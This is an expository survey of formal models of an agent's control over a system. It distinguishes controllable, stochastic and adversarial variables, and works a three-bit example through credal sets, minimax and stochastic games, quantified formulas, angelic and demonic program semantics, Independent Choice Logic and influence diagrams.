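# Formal representations of an agent's control over a system: controllable, stochastic and adversarial variables

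## Variables an agent sets, variables left to chance, and variables left to an opponent

A formal representation of an agent's control over a system is a mathematical object that describes what the agent can bring about in that system. The agent may be a person, a firm, a robot or a program, and the system may be anything whose parts can take different values, such as a card game or a farm. A farmer chooses which day to sow. The farmer can't control rainfall, but can estimate from decades of records how often each amount falls. The price at harvest may depend on an unprecedented kind of trade dispute, for which the farmer has no records.

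The day of sowing is a controllable variable because the agent chooses it. Rainfall is a stochastic variable, which follows a known probability distribution. The price is an adversarial variable. The agent assumes nothing about it, so any guarantee has to hold for the worst price. Probability theory and game theory each handle some of these kinds of variable. Attempts to represent all three in one mathematical object range from games with dice to the ambidistributions of the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

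Economists have long distinguished the stochastic from the adversarial. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of results over a group of similar instances, as an insurer does, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. His main example of uncertainty was business judgement. Uncertainty without probabilities is now called Knightian uncertainty. Knight listed "control of the future" among the ways of dealing with it, which in the terms used here means making a variable controllable.

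Knight also conceded that when only a single case is at stake, a person turns an opinion into odds and then feels toward it as toward any other probability. An agent that assigns odds to the trade dispute in this way can average over prices just as it averages over rainfall, and it no longer needs to treat any variable as adversarial. But it gives up any guarantee for the case in which its odds are wrong.

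*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) illustrates the contrast with two kinds of urn. The first holds two balls, labelled "true" and "false", and whoever draws a ball puts it back, so each label comes up half the time. The second holds at least one such ball, but the number of balls and the ratio of labels are unknown. Each urn of the second kind allows only one draw, so repeated draws cannot reveal the ratio.

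### Payoffs, world-models and worst cases

An outcome is a complete description of how the system turns out. A payoff function gives each outcome a number that the agent wants to be high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this function a "gamble", and its simplest gambles equal 1 if some statement is true and 0 if it is false.

Given a probability distribution p over outcomes, the expected value of a payoff function f is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome:

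E(f) = Σ p(ω) · f(ω), with ω running over all outcomes.

A ticket that pays 10 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 2.5. If a ticket pays 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, its expected value is the probability that the statement is true.

A world-model is one probabilistic description of how outcomes depend on the agent's actions. Steven LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* (2006) treats uncertainty as interference from a second decision maker called nature. When nature's behaviour depends on the robot's action u, the model is a conditional distribution P(θ | u), where θ is nature's move. The robot uses this distribution to compute each action's expected value, then chooses the best action. But the distribution has to be estimated first, and LaValle notes in the section *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* that this takes many independent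 trials of each action.

When the evidence does not single out one distribution, an agent can keep several. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of distributions, all of them plausible and none privileged. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. "Closed" means that it includes its boundary, so for any payoff on a finite system, some member of the set gives the lowest expected payoff.

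Suppose an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet that pays 1 if a red marble is drawn has an expected value of 1/3 under every distribution in the credal set. The same bet on blue has an expected value between 0 and 2/3, depending on the distribution. Under the maximin rule, an agent chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected payoff, which here is red, at 1/3 against 0 for blue. The urn's credal set lies between the single-member set that represents a known distribution and the set of all distributions, which represents total ignorance.

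How the agent classifies a variable can change what it ought to do. In an example of LaValle's, a robot has three actions, nature has three moves, and each combination has a cost, which the robot wants to keep low. If the robot has no idea what nature will do, the first action is best under worst-case reasoning, because it never costs more than 1. If statistics give nature's moves probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, the second action is best, with an average cost of −1. If the probabilities are instead 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10, the first action is best again. LaValle calls it dangerous to draw conclusions by assuming equal probabilities when data are lacking.

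### The three-bit system

A system of three bits is small enough to work out by hand and has one variable of each kind. The agent sets bit a. Bit c is a fair coin, with 1 for heads. Bit d is adversarial, so we can treat it as an opponent's choice. A payoff function assigns a number to each of the system's eight outcomes. Its guaranteed value is the highest expected payoff the agent can secure whatever the opponent does.

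He and Thielscher (2026), in *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games*, compute winning chances in games with both chance and an opponent, and their rule works here too. Write the variables in the order in which they take their values, and suppose that whoever moves later sees everything that came before. Then work backwards from the end:

- at a controllable bit, take the larger of the two values that can follow;
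- at an adversarial bit, take the smaller;
- at a coin, take the average, weighted by the probabilities.

A payoff such as "a is 1" equals 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it does not. The payoff "a is 1" is worth 1, because the agent sets a to 1. The payoff "c is 1" is worth 1/2, because nobody can affect the coin. The payoff "d is 1" is worth 0, because the opponent can always pick 0. Reordering the bits does not change these values.

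The opposite payoffs have the same values, with "a is 0" worth 1, "c is 0" worth 1/2 and "d is 0" worth 0. Under any single probability distribution, the values of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Here they add up to 2 for the controllable bit, 1 for the coin and 0 for the adversarial bit, so no single distribution over the eight outcomes can reproduce the agent's position.

Payoffs can take values other than 0 and 1. For example, a payoff could be the sum of 3 if a is 1, 2 if c is 1, and 4 if d is 1. Its guaranteed value is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, again in any order, because each side has a best value for its own bit whatever the other bits are. This is no longer true when a payoff depends on whether two bits match.

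### Who moves first, and who sees what

If the payoff is "a equals c" and the agent sets a before it sees the coin, either choice matches half the time, so the payoff has value 1/2. If the agent sees the coin first, it copies the result and the payoff has value 1. Backward calculation gives the same values, since the larger of the two averages is 1/2 and the average of the two maxima is 1.

An agent has more strategies if it waits to see the coin toss before moving. *Generalizing Consistency and other Constraint Properties to Quantified Constraints* (2007), a paper on puzzles with an adversary, defines a strategy as a function from the adversary's earlier values to the player's next value. The same definition applies when a coin toss sets the earlier values. An agent that moves before the toss has two pure strategies, 0 and 1, while one that has seen the result c has four: always 0, always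 1, copy c, or reverse it. The winning strategy is to copy c, which is available only after the toss.

The payoff "a equals d" has three cases. If the opponent picks d after seeing a, it picks the other value and the payoff is 0. If the agent sees d first, it copies d and the payoff is 1. In the third case, neither side sees the other's move before choosing. No ordered list of a and d can represent this case, because under He and Thielscher's rule each later mover sees all earlier moves. LaValle makes the same point about diagrams of games in *Game Trees*, where the same tree can depict a game in which the second player knows the first player's move and a game in which it does not.

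In the blind case, the agent benefits from randomising. If it sets a to 1 with probability p, the bits match with probability p when d is 1 and 1 − p when d is 0. The agent is guaranteed the smaller of these probabilities, which is greatest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The opponent can prevent the agent from doing better by choosing d with a fair coin toss. If the agent is not allowed to randomise, its guaranteed value is 0 even though the opponent can't see its move, because each fixed choice of a fails against one value of d.

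The opponent can know p without doing any harm, as long as it doesn't see the result of the draw. The 1/2 therefore depends on the agent having a source of randomness that d cannot track. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes a repeated setting with this structure, in which nature's choice in each round may depend on earlier rounds but not on the agent's current choice, which the agent may draw at random.

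In the last comparison, "c equals d", the agent sets neither variable, but the value still depends on whether the coin falls before or after the opponent picks d. If the coin falls first, the opponent can always avoid a match, and the value is 0. If the opponent picks first, the value is 1/2. Let q be the unknown probability that d is 1. The coin falls independently of d, so the chance of a match is q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which equals 1/2 for every q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White with the same arithmetic. White takes a statement about which the reader knows nothing, writes either it or its negation, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, and tosses the coin. The probability that the coin lands with the statement uppermost is exactly 1/2, although the statement has no probability.

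| The payoff is 1 if | Order and information | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| a is 1 | any | 1 |
| c is 1 | any | 1/2 |
| d is 1 | any | 0 |
| a equals c | agent sets a before seeing the coin | 1/2 |
| a equals c | agent sets a after seeing the coin | 1 |
| a equals d | opponent picks d after seeing a | 0 |
| a equals d | neither side sees the other's move; agent may randomise | 1/2 |
| a equals d | agent sees d before setting a | 1 |
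| c equals d | opponent picks d after the coin falls | 0 |
| c equals d | opponent picks d before the coin falls | 1/2 |

"Before" and "after" here describe which choices can depend on which. An opponent who writes down d a day early, but has read in the agent's plan that a will be set to 1, has the same advantage as one who moves last. The same issue arises in programming languages that combine fair coins with draws of unknown bias. Liell-Cock and Staton explain in their 2026 paper that, in the standard mathematical treatment, composing two such programs in different orders can yield different credal sets, because one unknown may depend on the outcome of another draw.

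They fix this by giving each source of ignorance a name. Suppose a program tosses c and then draws d from an urn of unknown mix. If heads and tails both lead to the same named urn, c and d match with probability 1/2, as calculated above. If they lead to urns with different names, the urn for heads may hold only 0s and the urn for tails only 1s, in which case c and d never match. Describing the urns only as "unknown" would not distinguish these two cases.

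### Opponents without intentions

These calculations work even if d has no will of its own. LaValle says that the robot can imagine a spiteful nature that knows the robot's action and makes the cost as high as possible, and he compares this outlook to Murphy's Law. Assuming spite gives a lower bound on the agent's result. If the agent secures 1/2 against the worst behaviour of d, it secures at least 1/2 against any other, including indifferent or friendly behaviour. For this reason, He and Thielscher call their winning probability a pessimistic estimate. It is also the probability the player can expect against a perfect opponent when the game has only two results and one side's win is the other's loss.

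Adversarial variables include any variable the agent cannot model with trustworthy probabilities, even if no opponent sets it. Examples are the price after an unprecedented trade dispute and the last digit of a calculation that the agent has no time to run. Arithmetic already determines that digit, but the agent can still treat it as adversarial and work out what result it can guarantee for every possible digit.

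With this caution, the guaranteed value may be far below the actual result. If d is in fact a second fair coin, "d is 1" is true half the time, but its guaranteed value is still 0. An agent that cannot model d must also decide what d may depend on, and each dependence it allows can lower the value it can guarantee. It may be reasonable to assume that the weather does not respond to the sowing date, in which case the lower values for "a equals d" and "c equals d" do not apply. A competitor's price, however, could well respond to what the agent does.

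We can avoid the difficulty by measuring an agent's influence inside a single world-model, but then d needs a probability like everything else. A representation that gives d no probability must contain the information in the table's right-hand column for every payoff function, not only the few listed. To describe an agent's control over such a system, we therefore have to state which payoffs the agent can guarantee, and how much of each.

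## Games and programs with chance and an opponent, 1944 to 2001

In a card game, the player's own moves are controllable, the shuffle is stochastic and the opponent's moves are adversarial. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave such games a general mathematical form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty* (Poole, 1997) summarises this form as a tree in which each branching point belongs to one player or to chance, which game theorists usually treat as a special player called nature. The branches from a point are that player's possible moves, and a path from the root to a tip is one complete play.

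The tree can also represent hidden moves, which a plain ordered list of bits cannot. An information set is a group of branching points that a player can't tell apart, so the player has to make the same choice at all of them. Suppose the opponent sets d and then the agent sets a. The agent has one branching point for d = 0 and another for d = 1. If each point is its own information set, the agent sees d and can always match it, but if both are in the same set, the agent has to choose a without seeing d.

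A strategy fixes in advance what a player will do at each of its information sets. Listing the agent's strategies as rows and the opponent's as columns turns the tree into a table, with the chance moves averaged into the entries. Let M(i, j) be the agent's expected payoff when the agent plays row i and the opponent plays column j. If the agent picks row i with probability x(i) and the opponent independently picks column j with probability y(j), the expected payoff is

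V(x, y) = Σ x(i) · y(j) · M(i, j), summed over all rows and columns.

The minimax theorem holds for every finite table:

max over x of min over y of V(x, y) = min over y of max over x of V(x, y).

On the left side, the agent commits to its probabilities first and the opponent responds, while on the right the opponent commits first. In 1928, von Neumann proved that the two sides are equal in a paper on parlour games. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, a review, treats that paper as the foundation of the theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

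For "a equals d" the table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Without randomising, the left side (the most the agent can secure) is 0 and the right side (the least the opponent can hold it to) is 1, so whoever commits first loses. With randomising, both sides are 1/2. By the theorem, the two sides are equal in any finite game when randomising is allowed, so a blind contest has a definite guaranteed value.

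### Nature as the opponent

Abraham Wald applied game theory to statistical problems with no human opponent. *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats such a problem as a game in which the statistician chooses a rule for turning data into decisions and nature chooses the true distribution of the data. Each pair of choices has an expected loss. Wald's minimax criterion selects the rule whose largest expected loss is smallest, which gave statisticians a way to choose when they couldn't justify a probability for each of nature's options.

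In "Games against Nature" (1954), the mathematician John Milnor compared the worst-case rule with other rules by checking each against a list of plausible conditions. One condition is that duplicating one of nature's columns should not change which option is best. Suppose a bet pays 1 if d is 1 and nothing otherwise, and the alternative is a sure 0.4. Under a rule that gives nature's columns equal probabilities, the bet is worth 1/2, so it is the better option. Splitting "d is 0" into "d is 0 and it rains" and "d is 0 and it is dry" lowers the bet's value to 1/3, which makes the sure 0.4 better. Under the worst-case rule, the sure 0.4 is better with or without the split.

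But the worst-case rule violates another of Milnor's conditions, that adding the same amount to every entry in a column should not change how the options rank. Suppose both options pay an extra 1 when d is 0. The bet now pays 1 in both cases, while the alternative pays 0.4 or 1.4, so the worst-case rule switches to the bet. No rule meets all of Milnor's conditions. Economists later gave axioms for maximin as a theory of preference.

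Whether to treat nature as chance or as an opponent can also depend on the decision. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) describes a commuter who, when choosing between a car and a yearly train pass, treats traffic as stochastic and compares average travel times. On the morning of an important meeting, the same commuter treats traffic as an opponent and picks the route that cannot make them late. Randour notes that neither treatment covers a commuter who wants both a good average and a tolerable worst case.

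### Games that move from state to state

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) extended the table to games of many rounds in which the table can change. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game.

The game has finitely many states. In state k, the agent picks an action i and the opponent picks an action j, neither seeing the other's choice. The agent gains r(k, i, j) and the opponent loses the same amount. The game then moves to each state l with probability p(l | k, i, j) and ends with the remaining probability, which is at least some positive number s whatever the players do.

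Working backwards from the end is impossible here because there is no fixed last round. But suppose we already had a value v(l) for starting tomorrow in each state l. Today's round in state k would then be an ordinary table, and the minimax theorem would give its value. The Shapley operator T does this for every state:

(Tv)(k) = val [ r(k, i, j) + Σ p(l | k, i, j) · v(l) ],

where "val" is the minimax value of the table with rows i and columns j, and the sum runs over all states l. The true values are those that T leaves unchanged, because a state should be worth the same today as tomorrow.

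Such values exist because T is a contraction, an operator that shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor. If two guesses about tomorrow's values differ by at most ε in every state, the entries in today's tables differ by at most (1 − s)ε, because the game continues with probability at most 1 − s. The minimax value of a table can't change by more than its most-changed entry, since a strategy that guaranteed some amount before still guarantees that amount minus the change. So after T is applied, the two guesses differ by at most (1 − s)ε. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting guess.

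Discounting future payoffs has the same effect on the expected total as a fixed chance that the game ends after each round. If that chance is s, the game is still running n rounds from now with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. In an endless game, multiplying each payoff by 1 − s for every round of delay gives the same expected total. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* use this to show that if no single payoff is larger than M in absolute value, the expected total is at most M/s.

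We can make a small example by playing the three-bit system repeatedly. In each round the agent sets a and the opponent sets d, both blind, and then the coin c falls. Heads continues the game and tails ends it, so s = 1/2. There are two states:

- In the guessing state, a match between a and d pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. If the game continues, a match leads to the bonus state and a mismatch leads back to the guessing state.
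- In the bonus state, the agent receives 1 whatever the bits are. If the game continues, it returns to the guessing state.

Let x be the value of the guessing state and y the value of the bonus state. In the guessing state, a match is worth 1 + y/2 and a mismatch is worth x/2. The table treats 0 and 1 alike, so both sides should pick each bit with probability 1/2, and the value is the average of the two amounts:

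x = ½(1 + y/2) + ½(x/2) and y = 1 + x/2.

The solution is x = 1.2 and y = 1.6. If we start from the guess that both states are worth 0, applying the operator repeatedly gives (0.5, 1), then (0.875, 1.25), then about (1.03, 1.44), then about (1.12, 1.52). The larger of the two errors falls from 1.6 to 0.7, 0.35, 0.17 and 0.08, at least halving each time.

Suppose we change one rule so that only a match on 1 leads to the bonus state, while a match on 0 still gives a payoff of 1 but leads back to guessing. The agent would now rather match on 1, but the opponent guards against this, and in optimal play each side picks 1 with probability only about 0.45. The guessing state is worth 6 − 2√6, or about 1.10, which is irrational even though every payoff and probability in the rules is rational. Raghavan asks for algorithms that solve stochastic games in finitely many arithmetic steps. No such algorithm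 can produce this value exactly, although the operator can approximate it as closely as we like.

Solan and Vieille credit Shapley with proving that these games have a stationary equilibrium. In a stationary strategy, a player's action probabilities depend only on the current state, so the agent in the example never needs to remember earlier rounds. The contraction argument fails if the game never ends and the players don't discount future payoffs, so proving that long-run values exist needs different methods. Mertens and Neyman (1982) proved this for finite games in *Stochastic Games Have A Value*.

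Many later papers study a simpler kind of stochastic game in which only one player acts in each state. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* calls these games turn-based. If the opponent controls no states, only controllable and stochastic variables remain, and the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under known probabilities.

### Formulas with a random quantifier

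Logicians have their own notation for games in which each side sees all earlier moves. The formula "there exists an a such that for all d, φ" is true exactly when an agent who sets a can make φ true against an opponent who then sets d. In "Games against nature" (1985), the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou replaced the opponent with a coin. Littman (1999), in *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability*, writes the resulting formulas in this form, with R standing for "at random":

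∃x₁ Rx₂ ∃x₃ … Rxₙ ( E[φ(x)] ≥ θ ).

The formula is true if there is a value of x₁ such that, for a random x₂, there is a value of x₃, and so on, so that φ holds with probability at least θ. Papadimitriou used θ = 1/2. Littman defines the formula's value by taking the maximum at each ∃ and the average at each R, and the formula is true if this value is at least θ.

Papadimitriou's main result is that deciding whether such a formula is true is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Formulas that alternate "there exists" with "for all" were already known to be this hard. As Feigenbaum (1998) explains in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, Papadimitriou showed that they remain so when "at random" replaces "for all", which means that planning against fair coins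 is as hard, in this sense, as planning against an evenly matched opponent.

Papadimitriou's formulas had no adversarial variables. Hunt, Marathe and Stearns (2001), in *Complexity and Approximability of Quantified and Stochastic Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, note that Littman and two colleagues later allowed "for all" as well, which we read as "take the minimum". The difficulty stays the same. According to *Class Description*, an online catalogue of complexity classes, Papadimitriou observed that machines with all three kinds of quantifier still solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. A program can evaluate the formula by trying every combination of values in turn. It needs little memory because it stores only one partial result for each variable, but its running time doubles with each added variable.

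To write a three-bit payoff in this notation, take the payoff "an even number of the bits are 1". In the form that Papadimitriou used, a conjunction of clauses with three variables each, it is

φ = (a ∨ c ∨ ¬d) ∧ (a ∨ ¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d).

Each clause rules out one of the four combinations with an odd number of 1s. For this payoff, the value depends only on which variable comes last. In ∃a ∀d Rc (E[φ] ≥ ½), the coin comes last and makes the count even half the time, so the formula is true. With the order ∃a Rc ∀d, the opponent moves last and can always make the count odd, so the value is 0. With ∀d Rc ∃a, the agent moves last and can always make the count even, so the value is 1.

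Littman tested how hard formulas of this kind are to solve in practice, using 1,000 randomly generated formulas with 20 variables each. Formulas in which every variable was random took the most work, although theory would suggest that those alternating "there exists" with "at random" are the hardest. A solver can skip one value of a controllable variable if the other already meets the threshold, but it usually has to examine both values of a random variable because both contribute to the average.

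Estimating the value doesn't help much either. Feigenbaum reports that any problem in PSPACE can be translated into formulas whose value is exactly 1 when the answer is yes and exponentially close to 0 when it is no. An efficient method for telling a certain win from a near-certain loss would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE efficiently.

### Programs with friendly, hostile and random choices

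A program can also leave choices open. *A tour through the programming choices* (Ribeiro, Ye and colleagues, 2024) traces two ways of reading an open choice back to the early years of computer science. In Robert Floyd's programs for puzzles such as placing eight queens on a chessboard, an open choice finds a value that leads to success if one exists. Edsger Dijkstra instead imagined a "daemon" that decides arbitrarily, so the programmer can count on a result only if it follows from every possible decision. The first kind, called angelic choice, sets a controllable variable, and the second, called demonic choice, sets an adversarial one.

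If a program sets x to 1 or 2 and the choice is demonic, the program guarantees "x is 1 or x is 2" but neither "x is 1" nor "x is 2". If the choice is angelic, the program can achieve any of the three.

Dijkstra reasoned about programs backwards. Given a program and a condition that should hold at the end, his method returns the weakest precondition, which describes all the starting states from which the program is sure to achieve the condition. An expectation transformer does the same with numbers. It takes a payoff function f on final states and returns the guaranteed value of each starting state. Write wp(P)(f) for the result when the program is P. If every program involved terminates, the rules are these:

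| Program | Guaranteed value before it runs |
|---|---|
| set x to e | f with e in place of x |
| run P, then Q | wp(P) applied to wp(Q)(f) |
| toss a coin: P with probability p, otherwise Q | p · wp(P)(f) + (1 − p) · wp(Q)(f) |
| demonic choice between P and Q | the smaller of wp(P)(f) and wp(Q)(f) |
| angelic choice between P and Q | the larger of wp(P)(f) and wp(Q)(f) |

The maximum, minimum and average are the same as in the backward calculation for the three-bit system. But a choice can appear anywhere in a program, including inside one branch of another choice. The rules build the whole program's transformer from the transformers of its parts.

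*Probabilistic models for the guarded command language* (He, Seidel and McIver, 1997) uses two short programs to show that the order of a demonic choice and a coin toss matters. In the notation of the three-bit system, each program chooses d demonically and sets c by a fair coin toss, and the payoff is 1 if c equals d.

If the demonic choice comes first, the result is the smaller of two averages, both 1/2. If the toss comes first, the result is the average of two minima, both 0. These are the values found earlier for "c equals d".

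The same paper also describes a program as a map from a starting state to a set of probability distributions over final states. A demonic choice between two programs yields every mixture of their distributions, like a coin toss of unknown bias. The sets are convex, like credal sets. When Q runs after P, the demon picks one of the distributions Q allows for each state that P can reach. After a toss of c there are two such states, so the demon can pick differently for heads and tails.

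Two ordinary assignments to different variables, such as setting c to 1 and d to 0, give the same result in either order. Chen and Sanders, in *Unifying Probability with Nondeterminism* (2009), trace the failure of this rule to the demon's memory of earlier changes of state. Their model also stores the state at the most recent demonic choice, which makes the length of this memory adjustable, so a demonic choice can depend on some past tosses and not on others.

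McIver and Morgan (2001), in *Demonic, angelic and unbounded probabilistic choices in sequential programs*, put all three kinds of choice into one theory. With all three, the order can matter in more than one way. Take a payoff of 2 if a equals c, plus 1 if c equals d, where an angelic choice sets a, a fair toss sets c and a demonic choice sets d. The table gives the guaranteed values:

| Agent sets a | Opponent sets d | Guaranteed value |
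|---|---|---|
| before the toss | after the toss | 1 |
| before the toss | before the toss | 1.5 |
| after the toss | after the toss | 2 |
| after the toss | before the toss | 2.5 |

Seeing the coin is worth 1 to the agent and 1/2 to the opponent. The order of a and d makes no difference here, because no part of the payoff compares them.

McIver and Morgan arrange the transformers in levels, each containing the one before it. The first level covers programs with coin tosses but no open choices. The second adds demonic choice, and the third adds angelic choice. Each transformer at the demonic level is a minimum of first-level transformers, and each one at the angelic level is a maximum of demonic ones. For each level, McIver and Morgan identify "healthiness conditions", which are algebraic properties that determine whether a function from payoffs to values can belong to that level.

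The levels differ in how the values of payoffs add. With only coin tosses, the value of f + g is the value of f plus the value of g. With demonic choice, the value of the sum can be higher than the sum of the values. For example, "d is 1" and "d is 0" are each worth 0, because the demon can make either one false, but their sum is worth 1, because exactly one of them always holds. With angelic choice, the value of the sum can be lower, since "a is 1" and "a is 0" are each worth 1, but their sum is also worth only 1. With both kinds of choice, neither inequality holds in general. For terminating programs, it is still true that raising a payoff never lowers its value, doubling a payoff doubles its value, and adding a constant to a payoff adds the same constant to its value.

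Ribeiro and colleagues explain that a plain relation between starting and final states cannot represent angelic and demonic choices together, because it has only one set of possible results for each starting state. They describe a remedy called a multirelation, which links each starting state to several sets of final states. One side picks a set, and the other picks a state from it. If the agent picks the set in a system with controllable a and adversarial d, it chooses between a set containing both outcomes with a = 0 and a set containing both outcomes with a = 1.

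In programs, as in formulas, later choices can depend on earlier ones. A program can still represent the blind version of "a equals d" with one more variable. The agent first chooses a probability p, the opponent then chooses d, and finally a biased coin sets a to 1 with probability p. The opponent knows p but not the result of the toss, so the guaranteed value is 1/2, as in the blind game.

### Choices owned by agents or by nature

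Poole's Independent Choice Logic states directly who controls what. A theory in this logic has five parts:

- a set of alternatives, each of which is a list of options of which exactly one will hold;
- a set of rules that derive everything else from the selected options;
- a set of agents, one of which is nature;
- a function that assigns each alternative to the agent that controls it;
- a probability for each option in nature's alternatives.

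Selecting one option from every alternative produces a possible world. The rules determine every other statement in that world, including each agent's payoff, so the only uncertainty is which options are selected. In the three-bit system, the agent controls the alternative {a is 0, a is 1}, the opponent controls {d is 0, d is 1}, and nature controls {c is 0, c is 1} with probability 1/2 each. Three alternatives with two options each give eight possible worlds.

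A strategy gives a probability to each option in the alternatives an agent controls. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its options, so in the basic version of the logic no agent sees another's choice. To let an agent see the coin, we can give it one alternative for what it does after heads and another for what it does after tails, with a rule that selects the one that applies. Poole requires the rules to be acyclic, so an agent can't base its choice on something that depends on that choice.

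Poole's example is a penalty kick in robot football. The kicker chooses left or right, and the goalkeeper has to jump before knowing which. Each direction is from that robot's own point of view. If both go left or both go right, the probability of a goal is 0.9. If the kicker goes left and the goalkeeper right, it is 0.1, and if the kicker goes right and the goalkeeper left, it is 0.2. For the kicker, the direction of the kick is controllable, the goalkeeper's jump is adversarial, and whether the ball goes in, given both choices, is stochastic.

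Either robot can be exploited if it always makes the same choice. Suppose the goalkeeper jumps right with probability g. Kicking right then scores with probability 0.9g + 0.2(1 − g), and kicking left with probability 0.1g + 0.9(1 − g). The goalkeeper does best when these are equal, which happens at g = 7/15. By the same calculation, the kicker does best by kicking right with probability 8/15. The chance of a goal is then 79/150, or about 0.527. Poole presents this as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. Because one robot's gain is the other's loss, the minimax theorem implies that 79/150 is also the highest chance of scoring the kicker can guarantee.

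In this logic, an alternative belongs either to nature, in which case it needs probabilities, or to an agent with goals. The logic has no separate category for a variable about which nothing is known. To treat a harvest price as adversarial, we have to invent an agent that controls the price and wants the farmer to do badly. Poole calls the distinction between purposive agents and nature a modelling assumption, and says that a dog may be modelled as either, depending on the application.

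Poole points out that if the other agents' goals are neither opposed to ours nor known, a strategy has no expected payoff until we specify what those agents will do. We can still find a guaranteed value by treating all the other agents as a single opponent, but this may be too pessimistic about a colleague who shares our goal.

### The unresolved conflict between chance and open choice

Since these papers appeared, computer scientists have looked for a description of programs in which chance and open choice combine with each other as smoothly as each does with itself. They have shown that some of the expected laws conflict. Mislove, Ouaknine and Worrell (2004), in *Axioms for Probability and Nondeterminism*, explain the conflict through two ways of distributing one kind of choice over the other. In their model, a coin toss distributes over an open choice. If heads leads to a choice between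 E and F and tails leads to G, the chooser can decide between E and F before the toss without changing the result, because the decision matters only after heads.

The reverse law lets an open choice distribute over a coin toss. If a demon must choose between two identical options, each a fair toss that pays 1 on heads, the choice should be worth 1/2, the same as a single toss. But under this law, both coins land before the demon chooses, so it can pick tails unless both show heads. That happens with probability 1/4, so the value falls to 1/4. The reverse law is therefore incompatible with the rule that a choice between identical options is equivalent to either option alone, and Mislove and colleagues give up the reverse law.

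Daniele Varacca's model, which Mislove and colleagues describe, instead gives up the rule that a coin toss between two identical options is equivalent to either of them, which allows a distributive law. *Probability and Angelic Nondeterminism with Multiset Semantics* (Ong, Ma and Kozen, 2024) lists many more workarounds, all needed because there is provably no suitable distributive law between sets of options and probability distributions. Most of these workarounds interpret open choices as demonic.

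Ong and colleagues use angelic choice instead and replace sets with multisets, which record how often each result occurs. At an open choice, their program splits into copies that each follow one option and toss their own coins. If both options are a fair toss that succeeds on heads, the program succeeds twice with probability 1/4, once with probability 1/2 and never with probability 1/4. The laws then hold, but the result counts successes across the copies, whereas an agent that had to commit to one coin before the toss would succeed with probability 1/2.

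Liell-Cock and Staton keep the demonic reading and use the named unknowns described earlier. In 2024 they proved that programs with named unknowns can be combined in any order that respects the flow of data, and that named unknowns give tighter bounds on the results than plain convex sets of distributions. Their unknowns are all adversarial or stochastic, so a controllable variable would also need an angelic choice.

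## Influence measured inside one world-model, 1984 to 2025

Most of the games, formulas and programs described so far allow for an opponent. Another approach omits the opponent and assigns probabilities to every variable the agent does not choose. We can then calculate the agent's influence inside a single world-model.

### Influence diagrams and controlled Markov processes

In 1984, the decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced the influence diagram, which represents a decision problem as a graph with three kinds of node and arrows that never form a loop. A decision node stands for a variable that the agent sets, a chance node for a variable with a probability distribution, and a utility node for a payoff. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value may depend on the variable the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent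 sees that variable before choosing.

The three-bit system has one decision node and two chance nodes:

- a (decision) → payoff
- c (chance, 1 with probability 1/2) → payoff
- d (chance, 1 with probability q) → payoff

Calculating an expected payoff that depends on d requires q, which the original description of d did not include. If the payoff is 1 when a equals d and 0 otherwise, setting a to 1 gives an expected payoff of q, and setting it to 0 gives 1 − q. The best expected payoff is the larger of the two, so it is 0.9 when q is 0.9. Its minimum is 1/2, at q = 1/2, which is also the guaranteed value in the blind game.

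We can add an arrow from a to d to let d respond to the agent, but then we need a probability for d after each value of a. We could also use this arrow to make d hostile, but a fixed response can be the worst case for one payoff and not for every payoff. If d always takes the opposite value to a, the payoff "a equals d" is worth 0, as it is against an opponent who sees a. But the payoff "a differs from d" is worth 1, whereas a real opponent would copy a and hold the agent to 0.

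The usual model for decisions over time is a controlled Markov process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. Adding a payoff function turns it into a Markov decision process. If we play the three-bit system repeatedly and define the state as the latest values of all three bits, there are eight states. In every round, setting a to 1 has probability q/2 of leading to the state with c = 0 and d = 1.

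### Interventions and incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turns the influence diagram into a causal model. Every variable except the decision gets a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and from a random term of its own. An intervention replaces one of these functions and leaves the others unchanged. It can fix a variable X at a constant or give X a new function g of the same inputs.

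A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing the function for X as well as its own policy π:

max over π of E(U) < max over π and g of E(U[X ← g]),

where U is the payoff and U[X ← g] is the payoff after the intervention. For "a equals d", an agent that also controlled d could always produce a match. Its expected payoff would rise by 0.1 if q is 0.9, and by 0.5 if d is a fair coin. The bit c has no value of control here because the payoff does not depend on it.

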